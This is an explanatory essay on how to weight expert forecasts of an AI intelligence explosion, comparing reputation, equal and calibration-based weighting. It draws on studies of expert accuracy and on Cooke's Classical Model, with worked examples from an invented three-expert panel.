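# Weighting expert opinion on an intelligence explosion by calibration or by prominence

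## Three ways to combine expert forecasts of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that would follow if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems and each gain sped up the next. This proposed mechanism is called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in full in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

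Some experts expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and progress to speed up enormously, while others expect the process to run into limits and level off. Anyone who wants to summarise expert opinion, such as a ministry, a journalist or a survey organiser, has to decide how much weight to give each person's view. They can give more weight to the most prominent experts, weight all experts equally, or give more weight to those who have forecast well before. These rules can produce quite different answers from the same set of forecasts.

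### Why an explosion might happen, and why it might not

AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that AI systems' share of the code the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. By Salvaggio's account, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they used to in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders cannot check this estimate well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most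 of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings.

A doubling of speed leads to an explosion only if the speed-up feeds on itself. Chan and colleagues express this condition using r, the "returns to research effort", which is roughly the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the amount of research labour doubles. If AI systems do all the research and the software becomes twice as good, the same computers can run about twice as many AI researchers, who then double software quality r more times. If r is above 1, each round yields more than the last and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady. If r is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

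Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data for three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent data suggest, progress would be ten times as fast as now after about 17 months. This assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. The estimates of r are also uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1, where the acceleration would die out. The estimates may be too high because they come from years when computing power was also growing fast, and some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on that growth. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training,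 and including those would raise r.

The main doubt concerns computing power, or compute. New training methods have to be tested in experiments, and a million AI researchers who share the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how far one can replace the other. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. Their first model gave 2.58, which leaves room for an explosion. Their second model, which counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing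 without extra experiments. The same small dataset (27 company-years) therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether one thinks AI researchers need experiments near that size. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

Sceptics also point to the rising difficulty of research. Chip design, farming and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that AI is no exception, and that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest to sustain itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a more explosive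 result from a model in which research sectors feed one another and higher output funds more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce runaway growth within six years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that economic models of this kind make runaway growth look too easy, and shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each cycle of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Large training runs, which are part of that cycle, now take three months or more. Growth could still be faster than exponential without meeting Ord's condition.

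New data may not settle the matter in time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or an early plateau, and each group could explain away the other's evidence. When the share of automated research tasks rises, the first group sees the feedback loop in AI research speeding up. The second replies that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, and that the hard ones remain. Until evidence clearly shows one side to be wrong, a policymaker who needs a probability has to get it from the experts.

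### Reputation, equal and performance weighting

Aggregation means combining several people's forecasts into one, usually by taking a weighted average. Each expert gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the organiser multiplies each forecast by its weight and sums the results.

In this example, three invented experts, A, B and C, estimate the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. METR (2025) put this question to real forecasters in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The acceleration occurs if some two-year period before 2029 brings as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as though they were extra hardware. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

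A gives the acceleration 10%, B gives it 60% and C gives it 25%. B is by far the most famous of the three.

| Rule | Weights for A, B and C | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation weighting | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 43% |
| Equal weighting | one third each | about 32% |
| Median | none; take the middle answer | 25% |

Reputation weighting gives more weight to experts with higher standing. Here it raises the forecast 11 percentage points above the plain average, and that increase depends entirely on who is famous. If A had B's fame, the same three opinions would combine to 23%. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether more famous experts forecast more accurately, which researchers can test.

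An organiser can weight experts by reputation openly, with a formula that uses citations or ratings from colleagues. More often, the weighting happens through the choice of whom to invite, since anyone left off the list gets a weight of zero. The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe was a closed meeting of people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, so the "no consensus" among experts in their report refers only to the people in that room. They may well have been the right people to invite, but a reader cannot tell what a different group would have concluded.

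News coverage works in much the same way. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, presented the paper on the news site Axios as a warning from "AI pioneers". Hinton, Bengio and Barto earned that description by inventing methods of machine learning, which is good evidence that they understand the technology but much weaker evidence that they can put a probability on its future. The literature is also small enough that the same people appear repeatedly. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote both the Chan paper and the economic model with the six-year result, so a reader who counts those as two independent opinions gives them double weight.

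Equal weighting takes the simple average of the experts' probabilities. It is appealing because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and nobody has to judge which experts are better. The median also ignores past performance, and one extreme answer cannot move it far. If B had said 95% instead of 60%, the average would have risen to 43%, while the median would have stayed at 25%.

Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who did better on questions with known answers. People often do this informally. For example, the host of the blog that carried Naam's essay recommended Naam as someone who had foreseen the rise of solar power and batteries. This track record is selective, because it leaves out any forecasts that went wrong, and it concerns a different technology. A proper version needs a scoring rule and a fixed set of "seed questions" that all the experts answer. These questions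 come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will. The "target question" is the one the study exists to answer, and its answer is not yet known. There are no seed questions for A, B and C so far, so there are no performance weights.

### Calibration, informativeness and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events and about 70 happen, they are well calibrated at 70%. If only 50 happen, they are overconfident. Experts who estimate quantities usually give ranges, and about eighteen of every twenty ranges they hold with 90% confidence should contain the true value.

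Informativeness is how narrow or concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it is right. Suppose one expert expects AI to start doing all AI research between 2028 and 2031, and another says between 2028 and 2058. The first range is a tenth as wide, which makes it much more informative but also much more likely to miss the actual date.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) describes two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One says 50% every day, while the other says either 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps people decide when to take an umbrella. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that informative forecasts are harder to keep calibrated.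 A forecaster who cares only about calibration therefore has a reason to quote the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general.

The Brier score measures both qualities at once. The score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

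*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) formally splits the average into two parts. The calibration part measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the actual frequencies. The refinement part is the error that would remain if someone corrected those probabilities, and it is small when the forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. The first says 50% every time. The other two sort the events into a likely half, of which 45 happen, and an unlikely half, of which 5 happen, but attach different probabilities to the halves.

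| Stated probabilities | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The person who claims certainty is overconfident and ranks last on calibration, but their forecasts are nearly as good as the best and far better than a constant 50%. Weighting by calibration alone would give the person who always says 50% the same weight as the best forecaster of the three.

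Another advantage of the Brier score is that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by misreporting what they believe. Glenn Brier made this point when he proposed the score, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), and scores with this property are now called proper scoring rules. Expert C, who believes that the threefold acceleration has a 25% chance, can expect a score of about 0.19 by saying so. Copying the famous B and saying 60% would worsen C's expected score to 0.31, while moving towards A and saying 10% would worsen it to 0.21.

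### A question that has not resolved

By 2029 it should be possible to score the invented panel on its own target question. If the acceleration happens, A gets 0.81 and B gets 0.16; if it does not, A gets 0.01 and B gets 0.36. But a single outcome would be weak evidence of who is the better forecaster, since events with a 25% chance happen one time in four. The scores would also come too late for anyone who wanted the forecast in order to prepare. Chan and colleagues warn that the time for action may be over once an intelligence explosion has begun.

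It is also unclear what would count as a correct forecast. METR (2026) notes that some people apply "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no humans at all. Two experts who give 90% and 10% may therefore be answering different questions. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky" and leave it for later work. The threefold question in METR's pilot is more exact, but no single benchmark can compare models of very different ability. Its definition therefore relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge the models' economic value, which means that settling the forecast would also require expert opinion.

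Performance weighting is difficult mainly because performance can only be measured on questions that resolve, and the question of an intelligence explosion has not yet resolved. An organiser who wants weights now has to score the experts on something else, such as next year's benchmark results, and assume that those who do well there will also do well on the target question. That assumption may fail here because a forecaster who extends existing trends can score very well on short-range questions for as long as the trends hold, but an intelligence explosion would be a break in the trend.

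## Six workshops that tested whether respected experts are more accurate

Reputation weighting needs no seed questions, but it works only if respected experts are also more accurate. Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011). In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 professionals in medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science, ecology and conservation biology. The groups mixed veterans with near-novices. In the public health workshop, for example, experience ranged from 0 to 45 years and publications from 0 to 220. This range made the test more likely to find a difference than if everyone had been equally eminent.

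### How the workshops ran

Participants first described their training, experience and current role to one another. Each then privately rated how well they expected everyone in the room, including themselves, to answer test questions about the workshop's topic, on a scale from 0 ("no expertise") to 10 ("highly expert"). A person's status was the average rating the others gave them.

The group then answered 5 to 10 factual questions. The organisers knew the answers from unpublished experiments, regulators' databases and similar sources. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. A facilitator showed the group everyone's answers, the group discussed the differences, and each person then answered again privately. In two workshops, half of the participants saw the other answers but did not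 discuss them. Leaving these people out made no important difference to the results.

Burgman and colleagues scored only the best guesses, so their results concern accuracy and not calibration. Because the questions used different units, they first rescaled every answer to between 0 and 1. On each question, the lowest value among the group's answers and the truth became 0, and the highest became 1. If r is an expert's rescaled guess and x is the rescaled truth, the error on that question is |log₁₀((1 + r)/(1 + x))|. An expert's score is their average error over all the questions. A perfect score is 0, and the largest possible error on a question is about 0.30.

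Suppose the true value is 40 and the answers run from 20 to 120. For an expert who guesses 60, r = 0.4 and x = 0.2, which gives an error of 0.067. Because errors are capped, one absurd guess cannot ruin an expert's score. But the score also depends on the other experts' answers. If someone had answered 1,020 instead of 120, the same guess of 60 would have an error of only 0.008, and the rest of the group would have nearly equal scores on the question.

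### Status and accuracy

The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. The agreement was strong even in workshops where most people were strangers who had introduced themselves for about a minute. Peer ratings rose with years of experience in all six workshops, but their links with publications and with qualifications were each statistically significant in only two. Status in these groups therefore seems to have depended mostly on seniority.

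Status was a much poorer guide to accuracy. The table gives the correlation between peer rating and error, so a negative number means that more respected experts tended to be closer to the truth.

| Workshop | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Animal and plant biosecurity | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2. Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
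| 3. Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| 4. Public health | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| 5. Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| 6. Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that you cannot identify the most accurate people in a group by their status, only by testing everyone.

The data do not quite support such a firm conclusion, because the groups were small. With 13 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be significant, and with 25 people, stronger than about 0.40. The frog biologists' −0.47 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.81 to 0.11. In the risk analysis workshop, the second-round correlation narrowly missed significance. Also, five of the six second-round correlations are negative, as one would expect if status helped.

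Pooling the six workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, gives a correlation between status and error of about −0.18 after discussion (95% interval −0.36 to 0.01), and almost the same before it. Higher-status participants may therefore be slightly more accurate. A correlation of −0.18 would explain about 3% of the variation in people's errors, and one of −0.36 would explain 13%. The true link could be somewhat stronger, because 5 to 10 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, and such noise pulls correlations towards zero. But the results are hard to reconcile with the participants' confidence that they could tell who would do well.

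Discussion had no consistent effect on how well status predicted accuracy. Several of the most experienced frog biologists improved greatly in the second round, which suggests that they had useful knowledge but had misread some questions or overlooked something. In the first biosecurity workshop, the correlation between status and accuracy moved in the opposite direction.

### The group average against the best-regarded expert

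Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. The average of the group's second-round guesses was generally at least about as accurate as the best-regarded member. In the risk analysis workshop, however, the best-regarded member was the second most accurate individual and slightly outperformed the group average.

This comparison favours the group because it compares the group's answers after the discussion with the best-regarded person's answers before it. Some of the group's lead must come from the discussion rather than from averaging. The result can still help an organiser choose between phoning one famous expert and holding a structured meeting, but it does not show that simply averaging opinions given without discussion would do as well.

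Averages can also be badly wrong when the answers have no upper limit. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that experts' percentage errors have very fat tails, so a few enormous misses can dominate an average. The error measure used in the workshops hides this problem by design. The problem matters little for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, but a lot for forecasts of when AI will take over AI research, since one person can answer 2028 and another 2500. Cooke also found that agreement among experts does not predict how well their panel performs, so a consensus on the date would not by itself be a reason to trust it.

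### Weighting experts by citations

Peer ratings from a workshop are a rather informal measure of reputation. In *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008) tested a formula based on citations instead. They used data from seven panels that the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set up in the 1990s to study the consequences of nuclear accidents, such as how radioactive material spreads through the air and enters the food chain. Each panel had four to eight internationally known experts, who had answered 8 to 55 seed questions.

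Cooke and colleagues based each expert's weight on how many papers by other panel members cited that expert. They left out self-citations, which in most cases outnumbered the citations from everyone else. They then combined the experts' forecasts using these weights and scored the result for calibration and informativeness. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly by chance, so a score near 0 indicates poor calibration.

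Citation weights beat equal weights in four panels and lost in two. In the seventh, on soil and plants, every method failed. Reputation did better than one might expect from the workshops, but much of its record depends on a few experts. In the panel on dry deposition, which is how particles settle on the ground without rain, the most cited expert received 41% of the weight and was also the only one of the eight with a respectable calibration score. The most cited expert on atmospheric dispersion was also the best calibrated.

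The panel on early health effects had the opposite result. Its three most cited members shared 87% of the weight, and the combined forecast had a calibration score of 0.002, compared with 0.09 for equal weights. The appendix by Cooke and colleagues shows that the best individual score of the seven belonged to the only member whom nobody else on the panel had cited.

A panel chosen by citations would have excluded that expert. When Cooke and colleagues removed the uncited expert from the early health panel, the calibration score fell from 0.09 to 0.03 under equal weights and from 0.39 to 0.02 under performance weights. Removing three uncited experts from the panel on wet deposition improved the equal-weighted forecast and slightly worsened the performance-weighted one. Cooke and colleagues concluded that their data do not support using citations to nominate experts. The same caution applies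 to closed workshops and joint statements on AI.

Performance weights scored higher than both alternatives in all seven panels. That comparison favors performance weights, however, because they were tested on the same seed questions used to set them. The comparison between citation weights and equal weights is fair because neither was fitted to the answers.

There is less evidence on weighting experts by peer ratings. An encyclopedia article on Cooke's methods, on the Wikipedia mirror Knowledge (XXG), mentions "a few studies" in which experts rated one another and the higher-rated experts tended to perform worse. This is a second-hand report of sparse data, and the pooled result from Burgman's workshops weakly suggests the opposite.

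### Citations and the prediction of experiments

A much larger test comes from economics. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under different incentives. Some workers earned a bonus for every 100 points, some raised money for charity, and others learned how they ranked against other people. DellaVigna and Pope then showed 208 academics the average scores under three of the incentives and asked them to predict the scores under 15 others. Most of the academics were economists or psychologists who study behaviour, so the questions were close to their own research.

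The average academic was off by 169 points per prediction, when typical scores were around 1,900. Academics with more citations were no more accurate. Among those of the same rank and field, being one tenth higher in the citation ranking was associated with an error about 1 point larger, which is well within the margin of error. Full professors' errors were about 16 points larger than assistant professors', but this gap shrank and became statistically insignificant after DellaVigna and Pope accounted for citations and field. Academics who had published on the topic of a particular incentive were no more accurate about that incentive.

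Rushing does not seem to explain how prominent people did on the survey. They did not take noticeably less time or care than the others, and the results barely changed when DellaVigna and Pope adjusted for effort.

Knowledge of the subject did make some difference. Undergraduates were off by 188 points on average, business students by 198 and online workers by 272. PhD students were off by 168, almost exactly the same as the academics, so training seems to have helped up to about PhD level, with no further gain from a distinguished career. The advantage of training disappeared when participants only had to rank the incentives from least to most effective. It may therefore be sensible for surveys that single out highly cited AI researchers to require knowledge of AI without giving extra weight to fame.

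The academics predicted that the 15 most cited among them would do better than average, but those 15 did worse. As in Burgman's workshops, the participants' results did not support their shared belief about expertise.

A single test question was more useful than citations for identifying accurate forecasters. One of the 15 incentives paid 4 cents per 100 points, and the academics had already seen the results for 1 cent and 10 cents, so a careful person could work out a good estimate. Academics who were 100 points closer on this question were about 10 points closer on the others. The effect was two to three times as large among students and online workers. When the most promising fifth of the students were selected using this question and measures of effort and confidence, they beat the academics. The same procedure did not pick out a better group of academics. One question may therefore be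 good for identifying weak forecasters but poor for separating strong ones, which is a problem for anyone weighting a panel made up entirely of specialists.

As in the workshops, the average forecast did well, with an error of 93 points, and beat 96% of the individual academics. This time there had been no discussion, so the improvement came from averaging alone. Averaging the forecasts of only five randomly chosen academics cut the error to 114 points.

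DellaVigna and Pope warn that their task was artificial and that people spent only minutes on forecasts that real advisers might study for weeks. The blogger Scott Alexander adds in his Slate Star Codex review, *Expert Prediction Of Experiments* (2016), that no established theory could have told the academics how the workers would respond. Physicists who predict the speed of a falling object have such a theory, and nobody would expect a random member of the public to match them. Forecasting an intelligence explosion is closer to predicting the workers' responses, because the existing theories disagree about whether an explosion would happen at all.

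### When standing can track skill

Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that experience improves judgement in some fields, such as weather forecasting. Forecasters put their names to predictions and find out within days whether they were right. This fast, clear feedback lets them learn from their mistakes and lets colleagues see who is good, so a forecaster's reputation can come to reflect skill. Experts do worse when feedback is weak or when they must adapt to a new situation.

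AI research partly meets these conditions. A researcher who changes a training method often learns within days or weeks whether the change worked, and close colleagues see the result. A researcher's standing within their team may therefore be a fair guide to how well they can predict the next experiment. Public fame rarely rests on a record of scored predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that better-known political experts were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Burgman, in the University of Melbourne's *Harnessing the power of experts*, says that all five research groups in a project with US intelligence found that experience, publications and status were no guide to accuracy. A person's record on similar questions did help predict accuracy.

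A better argument for listening to prominent people in AI is that some of them know things that others do not. The leaders of an AI company can see unreleased models and internal measurements of how much AI speeds up their research, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public assessment. This information could easily be more useful than forecasting skill. But access to it depends on a person's job rather than their fame, so a little-known engineer at a leading company may have it when a celebrated professor does not. People with access also often have money or careers at stake, and confidentiality can prevent them from explaining their reasons to a group. Colleagues of the experienced frog biologists could have used such explanations to check and apply what the biologists knew.

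Experts have had no feedback on their forecasts of an intelligence explosion, so nobody's reputation can rest on having predicted one correctly. A leading researcher's record of successful experiments is evidence mainly about the parts of the problem that resemble them, such as whether a particular training method will scale.

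## How engineering risk studies turn test questions into expert weights

Nuclear engineers need probabilities for events that have hardly ever happened, such as a reactor accident that spreads radioactive material over farmland. Some therefore weight experts by how well they answer seed questions. The best-known method is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s and set out in a 1991 book. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because the organiser treats each expert's stated probabilities as a hypothesis and measures how well the true answers fit it.

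The experts and the organiser commit to the method before anyone sees the results, so an expert whose forecast ends up with no weight has already accepted the rule.

### Choosing the seed questions

The organiser starts from the target questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, suggest thinking of a target question as an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. Describing the experiment exactly clarifies what the question means and often brings to mind similar experiments that somebody has done but not published. These can supply seed questions.

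The best seed questions are predictions about the subject itself. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of a panel forecasting the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. If the World Health Organization will publish the figures for 2015 to 2018 in a month, the organiser can ask the experts to predict them now. Past facts that the experts are unlikely to know are less desirable, and past facts from a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

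Sometimes the organiser has to take seed questions from neighbouring subjects because there are no data on the subject itself. One panel had to judge what a parasite would do to a species of oyster that it had only recently begun to infect. The panel's seed questions concerned the same parasite in a different oyster, and a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane admit that nobody yet knows how well experts can extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects. Anyone who writes seed questions for a study of an intelligence explosion will face the same difficulty.

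Seed questions should also take the same form as the target questions. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Seed questions should also require experts to judge how uncertain they are, not just recall facts.

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15. Specialists usually have to help write these questions, which rules them out of serving on the panel. This takes time, but Cooke and colleagues point out that organisers usually spend most of their effort making the target questions clear, which they should do anyway.

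### From three percentiles to a calibration score

For each question, every expert gives three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the highest. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across all the questions. With 20 seed questions, a perfect match would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bins.

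The three invented experts, A, B and C, gave the threefold acceleration in AI progress a 10%, 60% and 25% chance. Suppose they also answer 20 seed questions about AI. The organiser waits for the true values and counts how many fall in each bin.

| Expert | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
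| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.0000014 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |

B, the famous one, was 90% confident in every range, yet 12 of the 20 true values fell outside.

Let N be the number of seed questions, s the observed shares of true values in the four bins, and p the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The relative information, I(s,p), measures the gap between s and p and is the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p). It is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. If the expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N·I(s,p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (the four shares must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely). The calibration score is the p-value, or the probability that a variable with this chi-square distribution exceeds the expert's value of 2N·I(s,p).

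C's shares are 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15, so

I(s,p) = 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.45) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.45) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.05) ≈ 0.099.

Multiplying by 2N = 40 gives 3.96. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance about 27% of the time, so C's score is 0.27. For B, the same calculation gives 30.0, which a perfectly calibrated expert would reach about once in 700,000 tries.

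The score depends heavily on the number of questions. If B had answered only ten, with the same shares in each bin, the score would have been about 0.002. More questions make it harder to attribute a bad record to bad luck. An organiser comparing scores from two panels should therefore first recalculate them as though both had answered the smaller number of questions. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value in the lowest bin. The chi-square approximation is also rather poor with so few questions.

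Most real experts do badly on this test. Hanea and Nane plotted the scores of 322 experts from studies conducted before 2006, and 73% scored below 0.05.

The score treats a true value just above an expert's 95th percentile the same as one a hundred times higher. An exactly correct median can also lower an expert's score, because the true value then counts as falling in the bin below the median. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that four of one expert's medians were exactly right. That expert scored 0.39, and the other scored 0.83.

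The assumption that questions are independent may be a bigger problem for AI. A single unexpectedly strong model could push the true values of many seed questions into the top bin at once, so the scoring would count an expert's one mistake as many.

The Classical Model tests whether an expert's probabilities are believable in themselves. The Brier score does not, though it may seem simpler because it already combines calibration and informativeness. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, objects that scores of this kind reward honesty, which is not the same as quality. Suppose an expert gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. Each forecast gets the same Brier score whether the coin lands heads or tails, so 100 heads in a row would leave the expert's average unchanged, although the forecasts were obviously wrong. The Brier score can still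 show who did better on the same questions, since a second expert who had given heads a 90% chance would get a much better score.

### Informativeness, and why it cannot make up for poor calibration

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the Classical Model also scores informativeness. The organiser compares the expert's forecast with one that spreads the probability evenly over the range of plausible values. This range runs from the lowest to the highest number that any expert gave, stretched if necessary to include the true value, plus a margin of 10% on each side. For percentages, the organiser can use 0 to 100.

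The informativeness of a forecast is the sum over the four bins of p × ln(p/r), where p is the bin's probability and r is the share of the whole range it covers. Suppose the question is what percentage the best AI model will score on some benchmark, and an expert answers 40, 50 and 60. The two middle bins hold 90% of the probability but cover only 20% of the range, so informativeness is about 1.15. If the expert answers 30, 50 and 70 instead, those bins cover 40% of the range and informativeness falls to 0.55. An expert's overall informativeness score is the average over the seed questions. The 322 experts' scores ranged from 0.25 to 3.81.

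The score depends on more than the width of the range. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, because nearly half the probability lies between 15 and 17.

The organiser calculates the weights by multiplying each expert's two scores, setting the product to zero for anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and dividing each product by the total. With a cut-off of 0.01, the results for the invented panel are as follows.

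| Expert | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.0000014 | 3.0 | below the cut-off | 0 |
| C | 0.27 | 1.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

B is by far the most informative of the three but gets no weight. Even without a cut-off, B would need an informativeness score of about 350,000 to match C's weight, and none of the 322 real experts reached 4. Within a panel, informativeness typically varies by less than a factor of three, while calibration varies by several orders of magnitude. Informativeness can therefore decide between experts who are about equally well calibrated, but it cannot make up for narrow ranges that keep missing the truth. Cooke chose the two measures partly for this reason. A decision-maker who relied on B's ranges would have prepared for the wrong outcome on most of the questions.

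The cut-off makes almost no difference to B, whose weight without it would be about three millionths. The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty. Experts who shade their answers to gain weight will, over enough questions, fall below it and lose all their weight, so they can expect the most weight in the long run by giving the percentiles they really believe. This guarantee is weaker than the Brier score's, since it holds only over many questions.

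The theory requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. Organisers can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that everyone gets some weight. They can also try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. A computer could find better weights by searching freely, but Cooke rejects this because those weights would not generally reflect how well each expert had done, so experts would have no reason to regard them as fair.

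### How much one answer can matter

With these weights, the panel's probability of a threefold acceleration is about 15%, compared with 32% under equal weighting and 43% under reputation weighting. Strictly speaking, the organiser should not combine the answers this way, because the seed questions were about quantities and the target question is about the probability of an event. There is a version of the method for events, but it needs many more seed questions and hardly anyone has used it. The organiser would do better to ask the experts for percentiles of the largest growth in effective compute over any two years before 2029, then read the probability of a threefold acceleration off the combined forecast.

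The difference between A's weight and C's is also less solid than it looks. Hanea and Nane advise treating any calibration score above 0.05 or so as good, without reading much into differences between good scores. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so A's perfect score is partly luck. But the formula makes weights proportional to these scores. If one of the three true values above C's 95th percentile had fallen just below it, C's calibration score would have risen from 0.27 to 0.62, C would have had more weight than A (0.53 to 0.47), and the combined forecast would have been 18%. The method is much better at detecting serious overconfidence than at ranking the remaining experts, so B's exclusion is far more robust than the difference between A's and C's weights.

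When the forecasts are ranges, the organiser must also choose carefully what to average. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that AI will take over AI research between 2028 and 2030, and another is 90% sure that it will do so between 2058 and 2060. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2043 to 2045, when neither expects it to happen. Cooke and colleagues call this "a very common and rather severe mistake". The Classical Model instead averages the probabilities that the experts give to each date, so the combined forecast preserves their disagreement, with one peak around 2029 and another around 2059.

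### Reactor accidents and a volcano

The first large applications of the Classical Model were in nuclear safety. They included European and US panels that quantified the uncertainty in computer models that predict the consequences of reactor accidents. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang later weighted the members of these panels by citations.

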